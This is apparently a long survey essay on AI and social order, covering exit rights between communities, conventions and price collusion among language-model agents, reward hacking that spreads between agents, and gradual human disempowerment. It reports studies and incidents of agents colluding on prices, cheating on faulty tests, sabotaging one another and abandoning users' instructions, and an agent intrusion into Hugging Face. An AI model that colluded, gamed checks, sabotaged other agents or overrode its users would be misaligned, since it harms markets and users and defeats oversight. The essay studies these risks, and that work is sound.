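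AI could make small communities viable. Suppose one person in 100,000, or about 80,000 people worldwide, wants a particular way of life. If a community needs 100,000 members to support its own hospitals, schools and factories, these people are too few to form even one. If AI does most of the work in these institutions and 200 members are enough, they could form 400 communities.

AI advocates could also tell people what other communities are like, negotiate over debts and property, and arrange the journey. This would reduce two obstacles to leaving that Nozick identified, the difficulty of finding out about other communities and the difficulty of moving. An advocate would have to be independent of the community its client wanted to leave.

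Space could reduce conflict over territory. MacAskill imagines one group that cares mainly about Earth and another that wants to create as many happy lives as possible. If the first looks after what is nearby and the second settles distant stars, each might get 99.99 per cent of what it wants. The bargain works much less well if both groups want all the distant stars.

Most of the threats to this arrangement would weaken members' wish to leave. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) imagines governments that use AI to screen all incoming information, fit propaganda to each person's weaknesses, or create members who already share the official values. A community could do all this and still allow its members to leave. Ramsahoye presents these as possibilities and does not measure how well they would work.

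Nozick met the same problem in his thought experiment, where a person who creates a world by imagining it could fill it with slaves who want nothing more than to live there. He excluded this by forbidding people to imagine inhabitants in ways they know will produce this wish. As a law for AI developers, this rule would prohibit deliberately training AIs to be loyal to one community, but it would not cover loyalty that arose as an unforeseen side effect of training, even though the community would benefit just as much.

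### Someone who has never seen another community

A child raised in a closed community may have a legal right to leave without knowing that there is anywhere else to go. Nozick wrote that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he recognised that parents might object to lessons about a sexually freer community a hundred miles away, and he did not resolve the conflict.

Kukathas is more willing to side with the community. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) recounts Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who has friends, skills and a religion that gives his life meaning, but knows little of the wider world. Kukathas suggests that this man may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his beliefs. This is plausible for a contented adult, but it is a weaker reason to keep a child ignorant, because nobody knows yet whether the child will be content.

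In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, wanted the court to hear the children's own views. A compromise would let parents teach their own way of life but guarantee every child a basic education, contact with an outside advocate, and money at adulthood to start a new life.

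A digital mind created inside a community can leave only if somebody elsewhere will run it, so it needs guaranteed computing time as well as an open connection. It also needs control over its own copies, because otherwise the community could keep one inside after the mind leaves.

Copying allows a test that is impossible with a child. An inspector could run a copy of a mind outside its community for a month, show it other communities and ask whether it wanted to go back. If it refused, the original had probably stayed out of ignorance. But a mind built to be loyal would go back whatever it saw, so inspectors would have to look for manufactured loyalty in how the mind was made. The copy would also need a right to stay outside, or the test would become a way of trapping the copy.

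### A community that crowds out the rest

Suppose one community starts with 1 per cent of the population and grows by 5 per cent a year, while all the others grow by 1 per cent. After a century it has about a third of the population, and after two centuries 96 per cent. It can grow this large without attacking anyone, and if it buys land and computing power as it grows, people who dislike its way of life may eventually have nowhere else to live.

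Whether this is a failure depends partly on how the community grows. If it honestly persuades people to join, the framework is working as Nozick intended. As Bader notes, variety matters in this theory only because people want different things. But if the community grows by copying its members, it can displace the others without persuading anyone.

One remedy is to give each community a fixed share of land and energy. A community could then make as many copies as it liked, but the copies would have to live on that share. The framework would also have to stop communities from selling everything they had, or keep some territory in reserve for new communities. Fast-growing communities would correctly object that these rules favour people who prefer to stay small, but the alternative is to favour whoever grows fastest.

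Communities might instead defend themselves by closing their borders. Ramsahoye classifies the possible results by how well communities preserve their cultures and how open their borders are.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures persist** | Sealed enclaves that nobody can leave | Distinct communities with movement between them |
| **Cultures weaken** | Lasting stagnation | One culture takes over |

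The top right-hand cell is the goal, but Ramsahoye describes its borders as only partly open, since communities with no protection could end up in the cell below. If every community let people leave freely and restricted only who came in, nobody could move, because everyone who leaves one community has to enter another.

### Who enforces the right to leave?

A right to leave requires an enforcer that can make a powerful community let its members go, but nobody can leave the enforcer's own jurisdiction. The three main answers to this problem are a minimal world authority, mutual enforcement and physical separation.

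A world authority strong enough to overrule every community would be a singleton, even if it only protected the right to leave. It could help a single person against a powerful state. But its role would grow, because it would have to decide whether someone who leaves still owes money for their education, whether a suspect is fleeing punishment, and what children must learn. It might also have to deal with extortion, which MacAskill calls his biggest worry about spreading power widely. For example, a community could threaten to create suffering minds unless others paid.

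Nozick set aside the question of how to control such an authority, saying he had nothing to add to existing work on federations and checks and balances. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas denies that the framework is the same as Nozick's minimal state. Since nobody can leave a world authority, its subjects would have to control it through elections, courts and a division of its powers.

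Under mutual enforcement, communities jointly punish any member that traps people. Suppose a community gains 30 a year by keeping its members in, and each of 19 others can impose a loss of 2 a year on it by giving up 1 a year itself. At least sixteen of them must take part to make trapping people unprofitable. Each would rather leave the punishing to the others, and those that trap their own members have a further reason to refuse. They may even help one another keep people in. The United States Constitution, which created Deudney's main example of a negarchy, required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Mutual enforcement also fails if one community's AI is stronger than everyone else's combined.

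Physical separation makes conquest harder without any enforcer. Ramsahoye compares settlements around different stars to the mountain valleys and remote islands that once protected cultures from outsiders. But distance doesn't protect members from their own community. At a tenth of the speed of light, a trip to the nearest star would take more than 40 years. A digital mind could travel as a signal in about four, but only if someone at home allowed the transmission and someone at the destination agreed to run it. Separation could therefore trap members in a bad community, with no outsider able to free them.

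On Earth, the most promising arrangement may be a common authority with no army of its own, limited to inspecting communities and hearing complaints. The communities would enforce its rulings together. No single body could then impose a way of life on everyone, though a large enough alliance of communities still could.

### Keeping the choice open

These frameworks treat living by different rules as a permanent arrangement. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, proposes a provisional one called viatopia, which it defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines a near-best future as one at least 90 per cent as good as what humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well.

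The essay compares society to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before choosing a route. Utopians would instead head straight for a destination, but past utopias often look terrible to later generations. "Protopians" would solve urgent problems one at a time, but this gives them no way to choose between goals such as curing diseases faster and taking more time to make AI safe. MacAskill suggests that a viatopia would have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful collective decisions that leave many futures possible.

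Many communities with exit rights could be part of a viatopia, but the reasons for having them would differ from Nozick's. Nozick wanted the framework to stay voluntary permanently, and he accepted that people might use their freedom to stagnate. A viatopian values variety largely because nobody yet knows what is best, and could accept a single way of life if people chose it after long reflection. Ramsahoye goes further and counts "perpetual pluralism", in which communities stay different forever without moral progress, as a lesser moral catastrophe.

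The two views also lead to different policies. A permanent pluralist has little reason to stop a community from leaving for another star right away, but a viatopian might ask it to wait because nobody could call it back. MacAskill lists space governance and explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. A pluralist like Kukathas might also tolerate a community that shields its members from other views, while a viatopian would worry that those members could no longer reconsider their own.

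An 80,000 Hours interviewer asked MacAskill whether the idea was vacuous. He agreed that it is mainly a way to organise thinking, but said it rules out some plans, such as handing the world to an AI that follows one moral theory. It is also hard to tell whether a society is on track for a near-best future without some idea of what that future would be.

A provisional order needs an enforcer too. MacAskill's model is the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a procedure for making decisions and left most of the decisions open. But somebody would have to decide when people had reflected enough. Whoever had that power could end the provisional period early to get the result they wanted, or prolong it to stay in office. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether society should instead stay provisional for ever. That would remove the need for a final decision but make viatopia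 much more like Nozick's permanent framework.

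## Conventions, norms and collusion that arise among AI agents

Much social order is what Friedrich Hayek called spontaneous order, a pattern that grows out of many separate choices without anyone planning it. Languages and market prices are the usual examples. A designed rule, such as a speed limit, by contrast has an author, a text and usually a procedure for changing it.

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how one kind of unplanned pattern persists. Suppose a phone call drops. If both people ring back, both find the line busy, and if both wait, nobody rings. Once people expect the original caller to ring back, nobody gains by doing anything else, so the habit is a Nash equilibrium. It is also arbitrary, because having the other person ring back would work just as well.

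Agents have weaker reasons to keep other shared habits. Sellers who all charge high prices could each gain by undercutting the rest, at least for a while, so prices stay high only if something deters them. Agents may also copy one another when nothing rewards them for matching. Experiments with AI agents have produced all of these patterns, but some would probably last longer than others.

### Agents that agree on a name

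*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form conventions by themselves. In the basic set-up, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

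Whole populations settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed. In a version with only two letters, agents nearly always kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure.

The groups also developed preferences that single agents did not show at first and that testing agents one at a time would not have revealed. New agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose the letter M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, no different from chance. By their third meeting they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to the same history when the two letters were swapped.

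Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed quarter of the group was enough to change everybody's choice. Among language models, the necessary share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used, so a convention that everybody follows may be very easy to overturn. The 2 per cent was one agent in a group of 48 whose members remembered their last three meetings. At any moment, only about one member in 750 would have met that agent in two of those three meetings, so simple imitation of the majority cannot explain the change. The model must already have leaned towards the new letter.

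All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and they had no reason to prefer one letter to another. Agreement would be harder if different agents gained more from different conventions.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Tacit collusion means that sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Sara Fish and colleagues first tested language models for it by running pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no way to communicate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes and repeats this design. Fish and colleagues' agents raised prices above the competitive level and sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. When the researchers rewound finished runs and inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's notes, the agent set higher prices, so fear of retaliation was at least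 part of the cause of the high prices.

Larger groups can collude too. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of three to eight sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) combined AI models from four companies in markets with four sellers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results below come from the last 50 rounds. Profits are scaled so that 0 is what competing sellers would earn and 100 is what a monopoly would earn.

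| Sellers | Average price | Profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92 | 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 5 |

The GPT sellers did badly because they usually charged so much that customers stopped buying. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, so stronger models may behave differently.

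The payoffs show how retaliation could keep prices high. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, while the others each earn 0.08. If the others respond by returning to competitive prices, every seller earns 0.08 a round from then on. The price-cutter gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round, so a patient seller would not cut its price.

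But the agents seldom retaliated. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in only 22 per cent of cases and Claude in 18 per cent. In mixed markets DeepSeek earned the most, while Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, earned less than Claude.

Some of the high prices were not in the sellers' interest. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 alone would have earned about fourteen times as much under Lee's demand formula, which the agents never saw. The agents nevertheless described the situation as a stable equilibrium, though one seller experimenting with its price could have ended it.

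The way an owner sets up a pricing agent can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price each round could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another.

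### What stops the collusion

Differences between sellers can weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about the market. But a large and a small version of the same model still raised prices by 21 per cent, because the small one followed the large one's lead. Three patient sellers raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by only 3 per cent. Anthropic's groups of up to eight also colluded, however, so five sellers are not a general limit. Mixing models is not a reliable remedy either, since Lee's most profitable market combined two of them.

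Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek agents. A written warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits, as a court might for overcharging, brought prices close to that level. Adding a seller that set prices at random had the strongest effect.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one in markets where two sellers could collude by each specialising in a different product. Under the enforced ban, the rules and penalties were published in advance, one program checked the market results for signs of collusion, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of 90 runs without any rules and in 5.6 per cent of 90 runs with enforcement. The written ban made no reliable difference.

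These results fit the stag hunt with a fine, where a penalty works by changing what each player gains. They don't show who would enforce the penalties outside an experiment. The enforcing program could read every market result and never had to prove its case to a court, whereas a competition authority usually starts with much less information.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 23 November 2026) tested whether agents pick up rule-breaking from one another, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

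When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read one another's earlier submissions, each labelled with whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Labels had a large effect on copying but did not fully explain it. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, and both probably contribute.

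A warning from an honest teammate helped most if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record carried no label, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was already labelled "accepted".

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents and let every agent see the work of six neighbours without labels. The share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent.

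Cheating can also start without a planted example. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the evaluation system, and the trick spread first through a shared library and then through messages. Some initially reluctant agents adopted it under competitive pressure. Others objected, but Vaid notes that they had no way to stop it.

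None of these agents did better merely by matching the others, so they were not following a convention in Lewis's sense. That may make the behaviour easier to remove. If the check stops rewarding cheating, an agent loses nothing by being the only honest one, whereas a driver who alone switches sides of the road will crash.

### Agents that make their own truce

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and many sabotaged the others' work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

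In several runs, the Mythos agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest program would win, and the losers gave way. Nobody designed this small institution for them. One agent had privately looked for a measure of speed that would seem neutral but favour its own language, much as human parties bargain over rules. The losers also abandoned their users' instructions, so an arrangement that settles conflict among agents can still fail the people they work for.

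### Orders outside the laboratory

In the most serious known case, about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 test agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they developed shared conventions as they divided up the work. Törnberg judges that isolated agents would probably not have achieved the same results.

This case is stronger evidence than a naming game because nobody asked the agents to coordinate and they used their conventions for a difficult shared task. But it was brief, and all the agents came from one company. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, focused its investigation on 7 to 13 July. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, based on this and two other cases, that individually safe agents may not be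 safe as a group, and that copies of an agent may go wrong together.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents there for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them across community boundaries. *Form Without Function* (2026) summarises one study that found few toxic replies among 39,026 posts and interpreted this as a sign of self-regulation, but another that found coordinated networks of bots and widespread hostility to humans.

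Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports that only about 12 per cent of the site's 770,000 registered agents were active during one study, and that attempts to solve tasks together succeeded 6.7 per cent of the time. An earlier analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that a tenth of the posts received almost 97 per cent of the upvotes.

It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was the agents' own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users, while *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) describes both humans and agents as participants. Either way, people set up the agents, so a post may reflect its owner's instructions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) adds that a network can have the same shape as a human community without any real social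 exchange, because a few long-distance links can produce that shape. Moltbook is therefore much weaker evidence about norms than the controlled experiments.

### How long such orders might last

By Greif's standard, an institution lasts only if newcomers learn it. One of Vaid's experiments tested this on a small scale. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. The habit of cheating hardly survived a change of member or task. The naming conventions lasted longer, and populations kept the strongest ones until enough agents committed to an alternative arrived.

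None of the controlled studies lasted long enough to settle the matter. Two hundred rounds is a long time for agents that act every second, but Lee's market had no new competitors, changing costs or new products, any of which might have broken up the collusion.

The large numbers of agents also make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. Of Vaid's 20,111 agents, 16,129 ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw a cheat accepted. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents on one project, 18 gave their version of the code the same name without consulting one another. Testing a thousand copies of one model can therefore measure its behaviour precisely but reveals little about other models. If developers replace a model every few months, they may also wipe out its conventions. The share of committed agents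 needed to overturn a group's agreed letter varied greatly even between successive versions of Llama.

Finally, people wrote the settings for these experiments, and small changes in wording had large effects. Adding one sentence that explained how the check accepted work raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68, even before the agents had seen others cheat. In Garra's market, prices were above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with one set of instructions and 29 per cent with another, although both asked for long-run profit. The models had also learned from human writing about price wars and cartels. The experiments show that agents can form social orders quickly, but not that agents without this background would form the same ones.

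### Designing rules for agents

Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents and illustrates them with a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are agents.

| Principle | What it would mean in the journal |
|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | An agent's operator earns the right to submit papers by providing good reviews |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
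| Separate functions | Deciding whether a finding is sound is separate from deciding how important it is |
| Independent judgement | Reviewers run on different models and give their views before seeing one another's |
| Criticism and correction | Replications and challenges earn rewards, and published findings stay open to revision |
| Human direction | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
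| Adaptation | People compare different rules by experiment and revise them |

Some of these resemble Ostrom's principles, but Ostrom drew hers from communities that had lasted or failed, and no such record exists for AI agents. Törnberg expects side effects. For instance, if reviews earn credits, agents may write superficial ones or trade favours.

To test the principles, Törnberg would give populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. For example, one population might have to review papers, while in another reviewing would be voluntary. Researchers could plant errors in manuscripts and count how many each population caught. They would separately measure whether the agents kept to their authorised goals, because a more productive group might also be harder to control. Törnberg runs an experimental journal, MoltJournal, that applies several of the principles,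 but has not yet carried out the comparison.

Economy of Minds, an internal market, is a small test of this kind. The Kempner Institute reports that performance generally fell when researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auctions. On one set of mathematics problems, a group of agents improved from 15.9 to 57 per cent correct, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent using the same model. But the groups had only 10 to 17 members, and the test measured how well they solved problems, not whether they stayed within limits people had set.

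Ruan uses a much longer checklist, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Crossing these four functions with one another gives sixteen institutions, including courts, education and law-making. Ruan divided each institution into four functions and looked for the resulting 64 in the network of agents and services around Moltbook. At most 19 per cent of them were present.

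That score shows what is missing from Parsons's list, but it doesn't show what the agents need. Nobody has compared a population that has all sixteen institutions with one that lacks some of them. Ruan accepts that Parsons assumed societies tend to hold together, which may not be true of agents that gain by deceiving one another. Ruan therefore treats the list as a design to enforce rather than a prediction.

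*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes separating powers among AI agents. One group sets the rules for a task, another carries it out and a third checks the result before anything irreversible happens. The paper works through an imagined international payment but reports no trial, and it promotes a blockchain and token from Ruan's own organisation. Evans and colleagues want a similar division, also untested, between public bodies and companies. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI might check the government's own systems.

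Vaid's experiment with the AI reviewer tests one part of the idea, since a separate agent judged the work. Many agents still copied the cheats the reviewer caught, so a separate judge may be of limited use if everyone can read what it rejects. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record helps. However, honest agents could then no longer examine them to learn what to look for.

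## Whether humans keep a place when they are no longer needed

Törnberg's principles for institutions of AI agents leave the choice of goals to people, but people could lose that role even if no agent broke a rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that steady improvements in AI could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a coup or any plan by AI systems to take power.

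### The argument, step by step

In outline, the argument runs:

1. Markets and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because markets and states need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will be able to replace people in almost all of these roles.
3. Companies and states that replace people will outcompete those that don't.
4. Once nobody needs people, voting and shopping will be too weak to keep markets and states serving them.
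5. Human influence will therefore shrink, perhaps until people struggle to get food and shelter.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so people do most of the producing and most of the buying. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. But being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, as strikers and mutinous soldiers do. Slave owners depended on their slaves' work and still treated them terribly.

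The second premise is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do that other work too. They also expect people and companies to stop investing in skills they think AI will take over, which will hasten the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might lead to unrest, or to laws that halt AI progress, well before people became powerless.

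Competition, the third premise, is a problem companies cannot solve individually. Anthropic notes in a policy document that a firm that slows down alone loses the market to those that don't. The company would support government rules on the pace of displacement for all firms if disruption exceeded what the economy could absorb. Countries have no government above them to make such rules. At a July 2025 workshop on life after AGI, Morgan MacInnes of the University of Toronto argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model in which two rival states can reach an equilibrium that maintains welfare, though his result covered only the two-state case.

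Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If output grows to 1,000 while wages stay at 60, workers can afford what they could before, but they are relatively disempowered because their share has fallen from 60 to 6 per cent. If competition from machines then raised land rents tenfold, the same wage would rent a tenth as much land. Disempowerment would then be absolute, and people might struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy.

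Culture could drift in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear along with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it without human followers.

### Oil states and the vote

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work because they live on revenue from oil or similar sources. Political scientists call their countries rentier states. These governments can do without taxing most people, which gives people less reason to take part in politics, and they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have this effect far more widely, because governments and companies lose much of their reason to invest in people if AI produces most of the income.

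The comparison with oil states supports only part of the argument. Scholars still disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens little political power but provide well-paid jobs and generous benefits, while the foreign workers on whom their economies depend fare much worse. So people can lose political influence, or never have it, and still receive a large income. But these governments are run by people, who have relatives among the citizens and may fear a revolt.

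Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that European elites gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolt. In their model, elites can buy off an angry population for a while, but they cannot credibly promise to keep paying once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it lets the poor set future taxes.

Suppose elites can pay the people up to 60 in a year when revolt threatens, and they pay nothing in other years. A successful revolt would give the people 25 a year from then on, and a failed one would give them nothing. The people care about how much they receive per year on average over the long run.

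| How often revolt threatens | Chance that it succeeds | Most that payments can average | Value of revolt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year in four | 100% | 15 | 25 | Elites extend the vote |
| Every year | 100% | 60 | 25 | Elites pay and keep power |
| One year in four | 10% | 15 | 2.5 | Elites pay a little and keep power |

The last row shows that with automated police and soldiers, elites could prevent a revolt by paying 10 in each threatening year, an average of 2.5 a year, and would have no reason to share power. However, the model explains why elites gave people the vote, and it may be harder to take the vote away from people who already have courts, parties and newspapers to defend it. Threats of revolt are also only one explanation of how the vote spread.

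### Machines that build machines

A market could stop producing goods for people even if nobody wanted it to. According to the first welfare theorem, a perfectly competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which the theorem fails. Machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than one for one, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

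A simpler example shows how a small difference can have this effect. Suppose there is room for a fixed number of machines, and about one in a thousand is a mutant that makes nothing for people. If the number of mutants grows by 10 per cent a year relative to the others, ordinary machines make up only 7 per cent of the total after a century and 0.06 per cent after 150 years. The supply of goods for people shrinks in proportion.

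The result rests on the strong assumptions that machines can reproduce, that mutants pass on their tendency to multiply, and that the price system directs resources without distinguishing between the two kinds. An authority outside the market could change the outcome. In the simple example, the mutants would slowly die out if inspectors found and destroyed a tenth of them each year, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than 1. Inspectors would have to destroy a larger share if the mutants multiplied faster. Software can already copy itself, but it still needs chips and power stations that people build and can refuse to supply.

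### What an hour of human work would be worth

Comparative advantage, the principle economists often cite in answer to fears about automation, doesn't guarantee people a living wage. The principle correctly holds that even if AI is better than people at everything, it can be profitable to leave people the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. But if AI makes 100 units for a dollar, no employer will pay more than a cent for an hour of human work that yields one unit, so eight hours would earn at most eight cents.

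Wages could stay higher while computing power is scarce. If other uses for the machines raised the cost of those 100 units to $1,000, an hour of human work that yielded one unit would be worth $10. Wages would fall again once the supply of machines caught up, much as copying drives down the wages of copied minds. A shortage of electricity or land would help people less, because they need both to live.

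A human worker may also be worth less than their output. One topic of a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was how hard it would be to fit human employees into a machine economy. If a worker makes one unit an hour but delays machines that would have made three, a company would do better without that worker.

Some work may keep its value because a human does it. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, describes a fast-growing machine economy beside a human economy in which the "human touch" is the bottleneck. People may go on wanting human nurses, teachers or musicians, and wages for such work could rise as customers got richer. But if most customers have lost their own jobs, this demand has to come from people who live on capital or on payments from the state.

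### Who would protect human property?

People who own shares in AI companies could live well without working. Most people own few or none, so the state might have to give them shares. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control they give people over the capital.

| Proposal | What people receive | What has to go on working |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | The state keeps taxing companies and paying people |
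| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | The state keeps control of the fund and shares its income |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, perhaps with votes | Courts and companies respect small shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that the owner can direct, shut down or destroy | Nobody disables the switches |

People with a kill switch could withhold their machines as strikers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho mention the switch mainly to show how far the idea of control could go, and they acknowledge the immense risks of putting such switches in critical infrastructure. A switch also protects its owner only if nobody can take it by force.

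Powerful people might go on respecting these claims even when they no longer need the people who hold them. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, including the disabled and the elderly. In their account of how such payments could last, if one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others pay for the courts that punish the cheat, because they would be punished themselves if they stopped paying. By the folk theorem, this arrangement can be an equilibrium, but so can an arrangement in which the rich pay nothing. The elderly are an encouraging example but not a close parallel, since they vote and almost everyone expects to be old one day.

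AI systems might have their own reason to respect human property. Robin Hanson has argued that they would need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing humans would weaken that law. But law can protect some owners and not others, as the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans showed.

Even owners whose property is secure can lose influence. Suppose humans own 90 per cent of all capital and AI-run funds that answer to nobody own the rest. Capital earns 10 per cent a year. The funds reinvest everything, while humans spend part of their return, so their capital grows by only 6 per cent a year. The human share falls to 59 per cent after 50 years and 18 per cent after 100. By then humans are more than 300 times as rich as they were, so they keep their livelihood despite losing relative influence. That may be tolerable as long as the funds, which are now richer, keep obeying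 the law.

### What redistribution would cost

A basic income of $12,000 a year for 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion, or roughly 13 per cent of US output. Paying it to all 8.2 billion people in the world would cost $98 trillion, around four-fifths of current world output. After a second workshop, in December 2025, the organisers listed the enormous cost of a global basic income among their main lessons.

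Growth would make payments of $12,000 affordable. If world output were ten times as large, the payments would use about 8 per cent of it. Output would take 78 years to grow that much at 3 per cent a year and 24 years at 10 per cent. Another lesson from the workshop was that relative prices matter, not just whether goods get cheaper. A $12,000 payment might buy any amount of software but very little land.

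The state also has to find something to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages. In the first, workers' share of income falls and wage taxes bring in less, so governments have to rely more on other taxes, such as those on consumption. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption, so consumption taxes may not raise enough either. The state then has to decide how much of the AI capital to take for people now and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version of this problem, the best yearly tax rate on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent.

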